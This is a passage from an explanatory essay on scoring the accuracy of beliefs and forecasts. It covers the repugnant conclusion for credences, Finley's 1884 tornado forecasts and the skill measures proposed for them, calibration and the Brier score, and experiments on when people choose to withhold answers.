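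One response is to compare only people who have credences in the same claims. As Talbot, in *Repugnant Accuracy* (2019), explains, this restriction makes sense for judging whether someone's credences are rational, and the standard proofs in the field rely on it. It cannot tell anyone which questions are worth having an opinion on. Carr also argues that some comparisons between different lists must be possible. It is irrational to change a credence without any change in evidence, and dropping it altogether is one way to change it. By contrast, coming to consider a new claim is sometimes perfectly rational. (She leaves aside limits on memory, which might give ordinary people a reason to forget things.)

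Taking the average penalty instead of the total does not help much. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in one truth and then forms a credence of 0.6 in another. Her average penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.10, even though both credences are on the correct side of 0.5. She could also foresee that the second opinion would probably hurt her average, because if her credences match the evidence, the expected penalties are 0.16 for the first opinion and 0.24 for the second. As with the share of true beliefs, one safe opinion is enough for a perfect score.

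We could reward accuracy instead of penalizing inaccuracy, say by giving each credence 1 minus its quadratic penalty. Forming a credence then never lowers the total, and raises it unless the credence is as wrong as possible. Carr thinks it perfectly reasonable to hold that any increase in what people can consider is a gain. But someone who became certain of both a claim and its negation would also do better than someone who had never considered either, because one of the two certainties would earn the full reward. Carr also imagines giving a friend, Rachel, a separate name for use on Tuesdays, Srachel, so that one can wonder whether Rachel and Srachel are different people. If this created new claims, people might seem obliged to make up such names. Carr doubts that it does, because anyone who can think about Rachel on Tuesdays can already draw the distinction.

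Carr's other proposal is to give a missing opinion the same value as a completely noncommittal one. For a question with two possible answers, the noncommittal credence would be 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.25. We can therefore score each credence as 0.25 minus its penalty. If a person's credence matches her evidence, its expected score is

0.25 − *p*(1 − *p*) = (*p* − 0.5)².

This is never below zero, so she never expects to gain by dropping an opinion. She can still do worse than someone with no opinion, who scores zero: a credence of 0.6 scores 0.09 if the claim is true and −0.11 if it is false. On this measure, having no credences earns a middling score rather than a perfect one, and careless opinions do not improve on it.

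It is hard to say what a noncommittal credence is when a question has more than two answers. Pettigrew's godson might divide his credence equally among the three candidates and give Joe 1/3, or he might first divide it between Joe winning and Joe losing and give Joe 1/2. Suppose he has a credence of 0.4 that Joe will win, and Joe loses. His penalty is 0.16. That is better than having no opinion if the neutral credence is 1/2, which carries a penalty of 0.25, but worse if it is 1/3, which carries a penalty of 0.11. Carr admits that there may be no objective way to choose the neutral credence, and that the value of an opinion may therefore depend partly on how the person assessing it divides up the possibilities.

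### Phoebe and Daphne

In 2018 Pettigrew compared two imaginary people to ask how to weigh the number of a person's credences against their accuracy. Phoebe has credences in a million claims, all of them very accurate. Daphne has credences in the same million claims and in 999 million others, but each of hers is only slightly more accurate than inaccurate. The comparison follows one the philosopher Derek Parfit made in population ethics. If adding a life barely worth living always makes the world better, then a large enough population of such lives is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

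To put figures on the case, suppose that all the claims are true, that Phoebe has a credence of 0.99 in each of hers and that Daphne has a credence of 0.51 in each of hers. Scored as 0.25 minus the quadratic penalty, each of Phoebe's credences is worth 0.2499 and each of Daphne's 0.0099. A *critical-level* measure subtracts a fixed amount from the value of every credence, so that only those above the level count in a person's favour. If we set the level at the value of a 0.9 credence in a truth, which is 0.24, the results are:

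| Measure | Phoebe | Daphne | A person with no credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total penalty (lower is better) | 100 | 240,100,000 | **0** |
| Total value | 249,900 | **9,900,000** | 0 |
| Average value | **0.2499** | 0.0099 | undefined |
| Total above the critical level | **9,900** | −230,100,000 | 0 |

Daphne's total value is much higher, although she knows hardly anything about any of her billion claims. Talbot gives an example that makes this result look worse. One person is nearly certain of all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire, and another has a faint inkling of whether there is a particle at each of a vast number of arbitrary places and times. If total value is what matters, the second person does better as long as there are enough places and times.

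The average favours Phoebe, but Talbot points out that on this measure an omniscient being is no better off than someone who is certain of a single truth and has no other opinions. The critical level also favours Phoebe, but it makes nearly accurate credences count against people. With the level in the table, a credence of 0.89 in a truth is worth −0.0021 and complete certainty in a falsehood is worth −0.99, so forming 472 credences of 0.89 in truths would be worse than becoming certain of one falsehood.

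Another possibility is to let each credence contribute less as the person acquires more. Talbot objects that adding good credences could then make someone worse off by reducing what her existing ones contribute. Adding a few bad credences could even be better than adding many good ones, because a few would reduce the existing ones' contribution less. Talbot reports that Pettigrew accepts the repugnant conclusion for credences because he thinks every way of avoiding it has equally implausible consequences.

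### Whether uninteresting truths count

Talbot thinks a better solution is that accurate credences on boring topics are worth nothing, or so little that no number of them could equal one accurate credence on an interesting topic. The inklings about particles then can't add up to enough to compete with human wisdom. Ethicists can't easily solve the original problem the same way, because that would mean some people's lives hardly matter, however good they are for the people living them. But many philosophers already thought that some truths are not worth knowing, as the examples of sand grains and directory entries suggest.

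This does not settle the case of Phoebe and Daphne until we know what their credences are about. If all of Daphne's claims are interesting, she may still do better than Phoebe. Talbot says that this result would be easier to accept, or that there may be too few interesting claims to produce it. He leaves open what makes a topic interesting and whether that depends on practical concerns. His solution therefore needs a judgement about which questions matter, which a measure of accuracy can't provide.

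The proposal also weakens a major result. Accuracy theorists argue that credences should be coherent because, for any incoherent set, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. Suppose the archivist has a credence of 0.7 that Anna wrote the unsigned letter but only 0.4 that Anna or Bruno did (an example adapted from Talbot). These credences are incoherent because the second claim is true whenever the first is. If she changed both to 0.55, her total quadratic penalty would fall from 0.45 to 0.405 if Anna wrote the letter, from 0.85 to 0.505 if Bruno did, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if Clara did.

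Now suppose that Anna wrote it, and that only the claim about Anna is then interesting. The incoherent archivist's penalty on that claim is 0.09 and the coherent one's is 0.2025. Incoherence does better on the only interesting claim, so coherence is no longer better in every case. Talbot proves that the same problem arises for any incoherent credences in two claims related in this way, if neither is certain and one can be interesting while the other is boring.

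An accuracy theorist might reply that coherence is still the better choice, because a claim that looks boring may turn out to matter. The strength of this reply depends on how likely the claim is to matter, and Talbot argues that this likelihood must come from credences that are already rational. But credences about whether a boring claim matters are often boring themselves, so the demand that they be coherent needs its own defence, and so on without end. People who want everyone's credences to be coherent may need a reason other than accuracy. A traditional reason is that someone with incoherent credences may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but this is a practical worry, and few people will ever be offered bets on boring claims such as where a particle was.

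## Forecasts that are nearly always right and say nothing

In 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, tried to forecast tornadoes in eighteen districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day from March to May he stated whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. When he published the results in July, he counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the monthly figures:

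| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 per cent, without studying the weather. A correspondent who signed himself "G." had already written in *Science* in August that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95 per cent. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was Gilbert but has found no confirmation.

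Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, note that people now call this the accuracy paradox. If Finley had replaced all his warnings with "no tornado", he would have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72. When only the number of correct forecasts counts, a warning helps only if the probability of a tornado is above one half, which is the same threshold as for belief. Tornadoes followed 28 per cent of Finley's warnings and less than 1 per cent of his other forecasts, so he plainly knew something about them. But 28 per cent is below one half, so the best way to raise his percentage of correct forecasts was to disregard that knowledge and never forecast a tornado.

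Finley could even have raised his share of correct forecasts by withdrawing warnings at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, works out what would have happened if Finley had withdrawn about half of them, so that the number of warnings matched the number of tornadoes. He would have had 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct forecasts of no tornado. His share of correct forecasts would have risen to 97.4 per cent, although he would have missed 14 more tornadoes.

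Adding easy cases raises the percentage too. If Finley had made another 10,000 forecasts of "no tornado" for places and seasons where tornadoes never happen, he would have been right 99.3 per cent of the time. A surgeon who turns away difficult patients improves his record by removing hard cases instead. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Finley was right every time in some districts. A forecaster can achieve that in a district with no tornadoes by never warning of one. According to Murphy, the meteorologist Hazen stressed that the chance of a tornado on any day of the year is very different from the chance on the fifty or so days when tornadoes are likely. A test confined to those days would have been harder and more informative.

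### Gilbert's and Peirce's measures

Gilbert admired Finley's work and wanted a better way to assess it. He first left out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado and divided the hits by the number of occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both:

28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228.

He then noticed that a forecaster can get some hits by luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 warnings at random, he could have expected 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from the top and bottom of the fraction:

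(28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

The numerator is zero both for a forecaster who never warns, with no hits and none expected by chance, and for one who always warns, with 51 hits and 51 expected by chance.

In November the philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another measure in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible witness answers a fraction *i* of the questions and an ignorant witness answers the rest, saying "tornado" a fraction *j* of the time whatever the weather. When a tornado is coming, they warn of it with a frequency of *i* + (1 − *i*)*j*. When none is coming, only the ignorant witness gives warnings, with a frequency of (1 − *i*)*j*. Subtracting the second frequency from the first leaves *i*, the infallible witness's share. For Finley,

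*i* = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

His record therefore looks as if an infallible witness had answered 52 per cent of the questions and an ignorant one, who warned about one time in eighteen, had answered the rest. Someone who always warns or never warns scores zero (1 − 1 and 0 − 0 respectively).

| Forecaster | Share correct | Gilbert | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | **0.216** | **0.523** |
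| Finley with half his warnings withdrawn at random | 97.4% | 0.150 | 0.261 |
| Always "no tornado" | **98.2%** | 0 | 0 |
| Always "tornado" | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |

The share of correct forecasts ranks the first three in the opposite order to the other measures. Adding easy cases also has much less effect on Gilbert's and Peirce's scores. The extra 10,000 forecasts would raise Gilbert's only to 0.225 and Peirce's to 0.543.

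Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only existing measure suited to rare and severe events. One of their reasons is a flaw they see in a rival measure by the mathematician Myrick Doolittle. He multiplied Peirce's measure by the difference between how often tornadoes followed a warning and how often they followed a forecast of none. For Finley's forecasts, that difference is 0.280 − 0.009 = 0.271, and the product is 0.142. Doolittle remarked that Peirce had imagined a prophet who knows what the weather will do, and that one could derive the second factor by imagining a djinn who makes the weather do what the forecasts say. Ebert and Milne conclude that the second factor doesn't belong in a measure of skill, because forecasters have to fit their forecasts to weather they can't control.

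That is a good reason to leave it out when grading a forecaster. But someone who has just heard a warning wants to know how often warnings come true, and Doolittle's second factor uses that information. She could not learn from Peirce's score alone that 72 of Finley's 100 warnings were false alarms.

Another of their reasons is that missing a tornado is usually worse than giving a false alarm. They compare two forecasters who each have five hits and 500 correct forecasts of no event. The first has five false alarms and one miss, and the second has one false alarm and five misses. Both are right 98.8 per cent of the time, but the first scores 0.823 on Peirce's measure and the second scores 0.498.

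However, Peirce's measure weights misses by how rare the event is, not by how much harm it does. Suppose Finley had issued one more warning on an occasion when the chance of a tornado was *q*. His expected score would have risen by *q*/51 for the possible hit and fallen by (1 − *q*)/2,752 for the possible false alarm, so the warning would have raised his expected score if *q* was more than 51/2,803, or 1.8 per cent. A forecaster who wants the highest Peirce score should therefore warn whenever a tornado is more likely than usual. This treats a miss as 54 times as bad as a false alarm because tornado-free occasions were 54 times as common as tornadoes. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that the weighting becomes a fault when severe events are very common. It is also a fault when rare events are harmless, because missing an equally rare rainbow would count just as heavily as missing a tornado.

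### What a warning is worth

Peirce also suggested comparing forecasts by their practical value. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a medical paper, gives his formula for the average profit per forecast as

(*p* × hits − *l* × false alarms)/*N*,

where *p* is the profit from a hit, *l* is the loss from a false alarm and *N* is the number of forecasts. For tornadoes, *p* is what people save when they have a warning and *l* is what it costs them to take shelter for nothing. The total profit over Finley's 2,803 occasions, measured in units of *l*, depends on how much larger *p* is:

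| *p*/*l* | Finley's forecasts | Never warning | Always warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −16 | **0** | −2,650 |
| 10 | **208** | 0 | −2,242 |
| 100 | **2,728** | 0 | 2,348 |
| 200 | 5,528 | 0 | **7,448** |

Finley's forecasts are better than silence when 28*p* is more than 72*l*, which means *p*/*l* is above about 2.6. Always warning would catch the 23 tornadoes he missed but add 2,680 false alarms, so it is better than his forecasts only when *p*/*l* is above about 117. Between those ratios, his forecasts are the best of the three.

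The limits follow from a general rule. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, another medical paper, explains that a doctor who weighs profit *p* against loss *l* should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above *l*/(*l* + *p*). This threshold has the same form as the belief threshold, with *p* in place of *R* and *l* in place of *W*. When *p*/*l* is 72/28, the threshold is 28 per cent, the frequency of tornadoes after Finley's warnings. When *p*/*l* is 2,680/23, the threshold is 0.85 per cent, the frequency of tornadoes after his other forecasts.

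Peirce's two proposals agree only when *p*/*l* is about 54. At that ratio, always warning and never warning both make zero profit, and Finley's forecasts make 52.3 per cent of a perfect forecaster's profit, which is his Peirce score. At other ratios the score can mislead. A person for whom *p*/*l* is 2 would do better to ignore Finley's forecasts, despite his score.

In 1890 another critic, Nichols, stated the principle behind the threshold. Murphy quotes his remark that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather prediction. Medical researchers now routinely compare a model with two constant policies, intervening on everyone and intervening on no one. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, for example, makes this comparison for a model that predicts bleeding after the operation, at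 thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent. Reported bleeding rates are 0.8 to 3.5 per cent, so a model that always predicted no bleeding would be right at least 96 per cent of the time, but its net benefit would be zero.

The formula makes constant warning look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the hundredth false alarm does no more harm than the first and that people keep responding. Stephenson recalls the story of the boy who cried "wolf" so often that nobody believed him when a wolf came. If people stop taking shelter, warning of a tornado saves nothing, *p* falls to zero, and constant warning is no better than silence.

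Forecasters can also catch more tornadoes without learning anything new, by issuing warnings at a lower probability. Glahn (2005) describes Harold Brooks's analysis of American tornado warnings in the 1990s. Between the early and late 1990s, detections rose and false alarms increased slightly, which Brooks found was consistent with a new threshold for issuing warnings.

No single threshold suits everybody, so a forecaster may do better to state a probability and let each person apply their own, as the chemist might with her different customers. Nichols already thought people would find weather forecasts more useful if they knew how certain each one was.

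### Calibrated forecasts that never change

Probabilities need a different test, because a forecast of 30 per cent is neither right nor wrong on a single day. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, tornadoes occur on 30 per cent of the days when she gives them a 30 per cent chance.

Someone who had announced a 51 in 2,803 chance of a tornado (about 1.8 per cent) in every district on each of Finley's occasions would have been perfectly calibrated, because that is the *base rate*, the overall frequency of the event. But the forecast would have been the same at the most dangerous times as at the safest, so nobody could have used it to decide when to take shelter. It has no *resolution*, which is how far forecasts separate occasions when an event is likely from those when it is not.

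A forecaster can vary her forecasts and still have almost no resolution. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen compared two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883, and Murphy reproduces the comparison. Cold weather followed 50 per cent of the "warm" forecasts made a month ahead and 54 per cent of the "cold" ones. The daily forecasts were far more informative, with cold weather following 8 per cent of the "warm" forecasts and 95 per cent of the "cold" ones.

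The quadratic, or Brier, score takes account of both calibration and resolution. It originated in weather forecasting, as BSPS's *Accuracy and Calibration*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, points out. Group together all the occasions on which a forecaster states the same probability *f*, and let *o* be the frequency of tornadoes in that group. By the same algebra as for a single credence, the average penalty in the group is

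(*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The first part is the calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that remains within the group. Now let *b* be the base rate. If all occasions were in one group, the remaining uncertainty would be *b*(1 − *b*). Sorting them into groups with different frequencies reduces it by the average of (*o* − *b*)², and this reduction is the resolution. Averaging over all the forecasts therefore gives

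Brier score = calibration error + *b*(1 − *b*) − resolution.

For Finley's data, *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.0179, whoever makes the forecasts. The other terms depend on the forecaster:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0182 |
| Always the base rate, 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.0179 |
| Finley's, read as 100% and 0% | 0.0186 | 0.0025 | 0.0339 |
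| Finley's, restated as 28% and 0.85% | 0 | 0.0025 | **0.0153** |

Restating Finley's forecasts improves only their calibration. Their resolution stays the same because the two groups of occasions are unchanged. The restated version may be closer to what he meant, since he had said only that conditions were favourable for tornadoes. It is as well calibrated as a constant forecast of the base rate, so all of its advantage over that forecast, 0.0179 − 0.0153, comes from resolution.

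The difference looks small because tornadoes are so rare that even an ignorant forecaster incurs only a small penalty. It is 14.2 per cent of the base-rate score, the same as Doolittle's 0.142. Murphy explains that Doolittle's measure is the square of the correlation between forecasts and events, which is also the share of the uncertainty that Finley's two groups remove.

The restated forecasts have an unfair advantage, though, because the figures of 28 and 0.85 per cent come from the same results we are using to test them. A fairer test uses the March results to choose the probabilities for April. In March, tornadoes followed 6 of Finley's 43 warnings (14.0 per cent) and 7 of his 728 other forecasts (1.0 per cent), and the base rate was 1.7 per cent. In April, tornadoes followed 11 of his 25 warnings and 3 of his 909 other forecasts. If he had used the March percentages in April, his Brier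 score would have been 0.0123, compared with 0.0148 for a forecaster who used the March base rate. Finley's distinction between favourable and unfavourable conditions was therefore informative even though 14 per cent was too low for his April warnings, 44 per cent of which came true.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

In 2007 the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery recommended that forecasters maximise *sharpness* subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. A forecast that gives tomorrow's temperature a 90 per cent chance of falling between 14 and 18 degrees is sharper than one that gives the same chance to the range from 5 to 27 degrees. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a forecast is sharper the closer it is to 0 or 100 per cent. Unlike resolution, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before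 the outcome is known. But if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so sharper forecasts also have more resolution.

The rule explains why we should prefer Finley's restated forecasts to the base rate. Both are calibrated on the 1884 data, but his are sharper. The rule also rightly puts calibration before sharpness. A forecaster who cared only about sharpness could say 0 per cent every day, but that forecast would not be calibrated, since tornadoes occurred on 1.8 per cent of the occasions in the data.

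But the rule only narrowly excludes always forecasting 0 per cent. Real forecasts are almost never perfectly calibrated, so anyone who applies the rule has to decide how large an error to allow. If the limit were two percentage points, someone who always said 0 per cent would pass, and nobody's forecasts could be sharper. The ignoramus of 1884 would then do better than Finley with his probabilities restated. For rare events, the permitted error therefore has to be small compared with the base rate.

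The Brier score needs no such limit. It ranks the restated forecasts above both constant ones, though it hardly distinguishes a constant 0 per cent from the base rate. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, separates those two completely. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), one of six people forecasting a football match is certain of a draw, and Brazil wins. His Brier penalty is 1, the largest possible, but his logarithmic penalty is infinite. A forecaster who always gave tornadoes a 0 per cent chance would incur the same infinite penalty the first time one occurred.

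### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

A forecaster has to know the base rate to forecast it. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing the base rate or anything else about the process that produces the weather. She needs only a record of her past forecasts and their results, and a way to make random choices.

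The random choices are necessary because no fixed rule works against every possible sequence of events. An opponent who controlled the weather and could predict her forecasts could send a tornado whenever she stated a probability below 50 per cent, and hold it back whenever she stated 50 per cent or more. Her stated probabilities would then never match how often tornadoes followed them. If she chooses partly at random, he may know her method but he can't be sure of her next forecast.

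In one simple method, she states only multiples of 10 per cent. For each of these she keeps a balance, the number of tornadoes that have followed that forecast minus the number it implied. If she has said 30 per cent ten times and five tornadoes followed, the balance is 5 − 3 = 2. If any balance is exactly zero, she uses that forecast. Otherwise she looks for two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive balance and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair always exists because the balance for 0 per cent can't be negative and the balance for 100 per cent can't be positive.

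Suppose the balance for 30 per cent is 2 and the balance for 40 per cent is −1. She says 30 per cent with a probability of one third and 40 per cent with a probability of two thirds, giving less weight to the forecast with the larger balance. A tornado would worsen the first balance if she said 30 per cent and improve the second if she said 40 per cent, and a quiet day would do the opposite. With these weights, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whatever the weather does. In the long run, the gap between the frequencies and her stated probabilities shrinks to about the spacing between her forecasts, and she can reduce it further by using finer steps.

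A good calibration record over many years therefore doesn't show that a forecaster understands the weather, but it does have some value for people who use the forecasts. If stated probabilities match frequencies, a person who takes shelter whenever the probability exceeds her own threshold will do at least as well, over the whole record, as she would by always or never taking shelter. With base-rate forecasts, she does exactly as well as the better of those two policies.

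Forecasters can also improve their apparent calibration by hiding what they know. Suppose a forecaster has given a 30 per cent chance of rain on ten days, and it rained on four of them. On each of the next three days she is certain, correctly, that it will stay dry. If she says 0 per cent, the rate of rain for her 30 per cent forecasts stays at 40 per cent. If she says 30 per cent instead, the rate falls to 4 days out of 13, or 30.8 per cent, and those forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. Each false report incurs a Brier penalty of 0.09, which an honest forecast would have avoided.

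In 2024 Nika Haghtalab and colleagues studied this problem for forecasts made one after another. They found that under every existing measure of calibration, an honest forecaster could in some cases expect a much larger penalty than a strategic one, and they proposed a measure that greatly reduces the advantage of being strategic. In 2025 Jason Hartline, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu designed a measure for forecasts assessed together as a batch, under which no one can lower the expected penalty by departing from the true probabilities. A forecaster assessed this way has no reason to hide what she knows about tomorrow's weather, but one who knows only the base rate and honestly states it every day will still appear well calibrated.

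## What people and language models do when they may decline to answer

An exam candidate can usually leave a question blank, and whether she should depends on how the examiner marks. If only right answers count, a guess can't lower her mark, so she should answer every question, even one she hasn't had time to read. If the examiner only deducts marks for wrong answers, she can get the best possible mark by leaving the whole paper blank.

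Many examiners avoid both results by giving one mark for a right answer and taking off part of a mark for a wrong one, a practice known as negative marking. Suppose each question has *k* options, of which one is right, and a wrong answer costs *c*. Someone who picks an option blindly is right with probability 1/*k*, so her expected mark is

1/*k* − *c*(*k* − 1)/*k*.

This is zero when *c* = 1/(*k* − 1). With five options the penalty is a quarter of a mark, and with two it is a whole mark.

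For example, suppose a candidate knows 30 of the answers on a 60-question paper with five options per question, and guesses the other 30. She can expect to guess 6 right and 24 wrong. Without a penalty she would score 36. If each wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark, she would score 30, the number she knew. This holds only on average. Someone who guesses all 60 answers can expect 12 right and a mark of zero, but she will score 5 if she happens to get 16 right.

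The penalty removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but candidates who can rule out some options still gain by guessing. A candidate who can narrow *k* options to *m* gains an average of (*k* − *m*)/(*m*(*k* − 1)) marks by choosing among them. With five options narrowed to two, that is 0.375 of a mark. If two candidates can each do this on twenty questions, and one guesses while the other leaves them blank, the one who guesses can expect 7.5 more marks, although both know the same amount. Scores under negative marking therefore partly measure willingness to guess.

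In the belief threshold, *R* is 1 and *W* is 1/(*k* − 1), so a candidate should answer whenever her credence is above 1/*k*, which is 20 per cent with five options. An examiner who wants people to answer only when they are fairly sure needs a much larger penalty. *No Special K!* (2007) used questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Some participants lost a quarter of a point for each error, and others lost four points, which raises the threshold to 80 per cent.

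### Choosing what to report from memory

How well these schemes work depends on whether people can tell which of their answers are right. The psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith tested this by letting people withhold answers. They measured *accuracy* as the share of the answers people gave that were right, and *quantity* as the share of all the questions they answered correctly. A witness who names three of the five people who entered a bar, and nobody else, has an accuracy of 100 per cent and a quantity of 60 per cent. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her accuracy falls to 75 per cent and her quantity stays the same.

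When people have to answer every question, the two measures are equal. They can differ only when people may decline to answer. A person can then get perfect accuracy by giving one safe answer, just as one safe belief is enough for a perfect share of true beliefs.

Koriat and Goldsmith (1994), in *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts*, first gave 89 psychology students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who composed the "Moonlight Sonata". Some had to recall the answer and others chose from five options. Within each group, some had to answer everything and others could leave questions out. A right answer earned one shekel (about 50 cents) and a wrong one lost a shekel, on a random sample of 15 questions, and nobody had to pay a net loss. In a later experiment, 56 other students could also leave questions out, but a single wrong answer forfeited all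 their winnings. The average percentages were:

| Rule | Recall: accuracy | Recall: quantity | Options: accuracy | Options: quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 47.6 | 47.6 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| May decline, an error costs one shekel | 76.6 | 47.8 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| May decline, one error forfeits everything | 90.1 | 36.3 | 92.7 | 46.4 |

Being free to decline raised the accuracy of recall by 29 points without reducing the number of right answers, because people mostly withheld wrong ones. When the experimenters made them answer the questions they had skipped, only 14 per cent of the recalled answers were right. On multiple-choice questions the figure was 31 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent expected from blind guessing. A separate experiment with 60 people and a list of 35 words gave similar results. People who chose among options improved their accuracy from 66 to 85 per cent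 when they could decline, and the number of right answers they gave hardly changed.

Under the forfeit rule, people who recalled their answers withheld an average of 8.6 right ones, compared with 3.1 under the milder rule. When people chose from options, the average rose from 4.3 to 14.6. They set a stricter standard for answering, so more of what they knew failed to meet it. They had not become better at remembering or at recognising their mistakes.

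How strict they should have been depends on how many answers they were already giving. Suppose someone has decided to give *n* answers and is considering another, which has a probability *p* of being right, independent of the rest. If the first *n* are all right, she wins *n* shekels without the extra answer. With it, she has a chance *p* of winning *n* + 1 shekels and otherwise wins nothing. She should therefore add it only if *p*(*n* + 1) is greater than *n*, or equivalently if *p* is above *n*/(*n* + 1). The first answer is always worth giving, because she has nothing to lose, but the twenty-fifth needs a probability above 96 per cent.

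This rule has no trivial solution, since a person who answers nothing wins nothing. It also demands very good judgement. A quarter of the students gave only right answers and won an average of 24 shekels. The others gave about 28 answers, about 3 of them wrong, and won nothing.

### How well people judge their own answers

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied how people decide whether to answer. First, 71 students had to answer all 60 questions on a test and state how likely each answer was to be right. They then took the same test again, but could skip questions. For some students, the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one. For others, it was ten times the reward.

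The students judged the accuracy of their answers quite well. Those who recalled their answers had an average confidence of 50 per cent and were right 47 per cent of the time. The students also relied heavily on their confidence when deciding whether to answer. It averaged 89 per cent for the answers they gave and 29 per cent for those they withheld. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated the confidence level above which each student would answer, and these thresholds correctly described 92 per cent of the decisions.

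The average threshold was 61 per cent when errors cost one shekel and 84 per cent when they cost ten. Maximizing expected winnings required thresholds of 50 and 91 per cent (10/11), so the students responded to the larger penalty, but not strongly enough. They may not have been too cautious under the smaller one, because the estimation method gives an upper limit for each threshold. The promise that nobody would have to pay a loss may also have made the heavy penalty less frightening. Without that promise, a student facing it would have needed 91 per cent accuracy to break even. Accuracy averaged 88 per cent for recall and 91 per cent with options, so these students did roughly as well as if they had handed in a blank paper.

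Because the same people took both tests, this experiment also gives a better estimate of how much the option to decline reduces right answers. Under the smaller penalty, students gave about a fifth fewer right answers on recall questions when they could decline, and about a quarter fewer on multiple-choice questions. The first study compared different groups of people, which may be why the reduction had seemed so small.

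In a second experiment, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Thirty students answered a mix of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, which readily bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, many people are sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra. The penalty for a wrong answer again equaled the reward for a right one.

| Questions | Right when they had to answer | Accuracy when they could decline | Quantity when they could decline |
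|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

The students used much the same confidence threshold for both kinds of question. Confidence accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in whether an answer was right on the ordinary questions, but 3 per cent on the deceptive ones. With an accuracy of 21 per cent on the deceptive questions, they lost money and would have done better to leave all of them blank, but they could not tell which questions were deceptive.

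The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith made another set from ordinary and very difficult questions. People who had to answer these were right just as rarely (11.2 per cent), but the freedom to decline raised accuracy to 63 per cent. The benefit of declining therefore depends on how well a person can separate what she knows from what she doesn't, not on how much she knows. Resolution measures the same ability in a forecaster.

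*No Special K!* proposes analysing such choices with signal detection theory instead, which treats telling one's right answers from wrong ones like telling a faint signal from noise. This would change how researchers measure people's judgement, but it would not make a penalty useful to someone whose judgement is poor.

### Narrow estimates that miss and wide ones that don't

A person who is unsure can also give a vaguer answer instead of declining. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended their account to this choice, and their preliminary results suggested that people weigh accuracy against informativeness here too. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) describe two men who arrive at a meeting at 5.15. John had promised to arrive at 5.00, and Bill had said "fivish". John seems later because he gave a more precise time.

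If the only aim is to contain the truth, the best estimate of any quantity is the widest one. In three studies in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates by preference. In one case they compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. They knew that the correct number was 159. Ninety per cent preferred 140 to 150, although only the wider range contained the correct number.

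This example is less decisive than it looks, because a person who ignored the widths and compared only the midpoints would also have chosen the narrow range. Its midpoint, 145, is off by 14, while the wide range's midpoint, 175, is off by 16. But the preference is still hard to explain if people care only about whether a range contains the truth.

Yaniv and Foster explain such preferences by adding together two considerations. The first is the size of the error compared with the precision claimed. If *t* is the true value, *m* the middle of the range and *g* its width, this is |*t* − *m*|/*g*, which is 1.4 for the narrow range and 0.064 for the wide one. The second is informativeness, which falls as the range gets wider. One simple version would give each estimate a penalty of

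|*t* − *m*|/*g* + α ln *g*,

where ln is the natural logarithm and α is the weight on informativeness. The narrow range then has the smaller penalty whenever α is above about 0.42.

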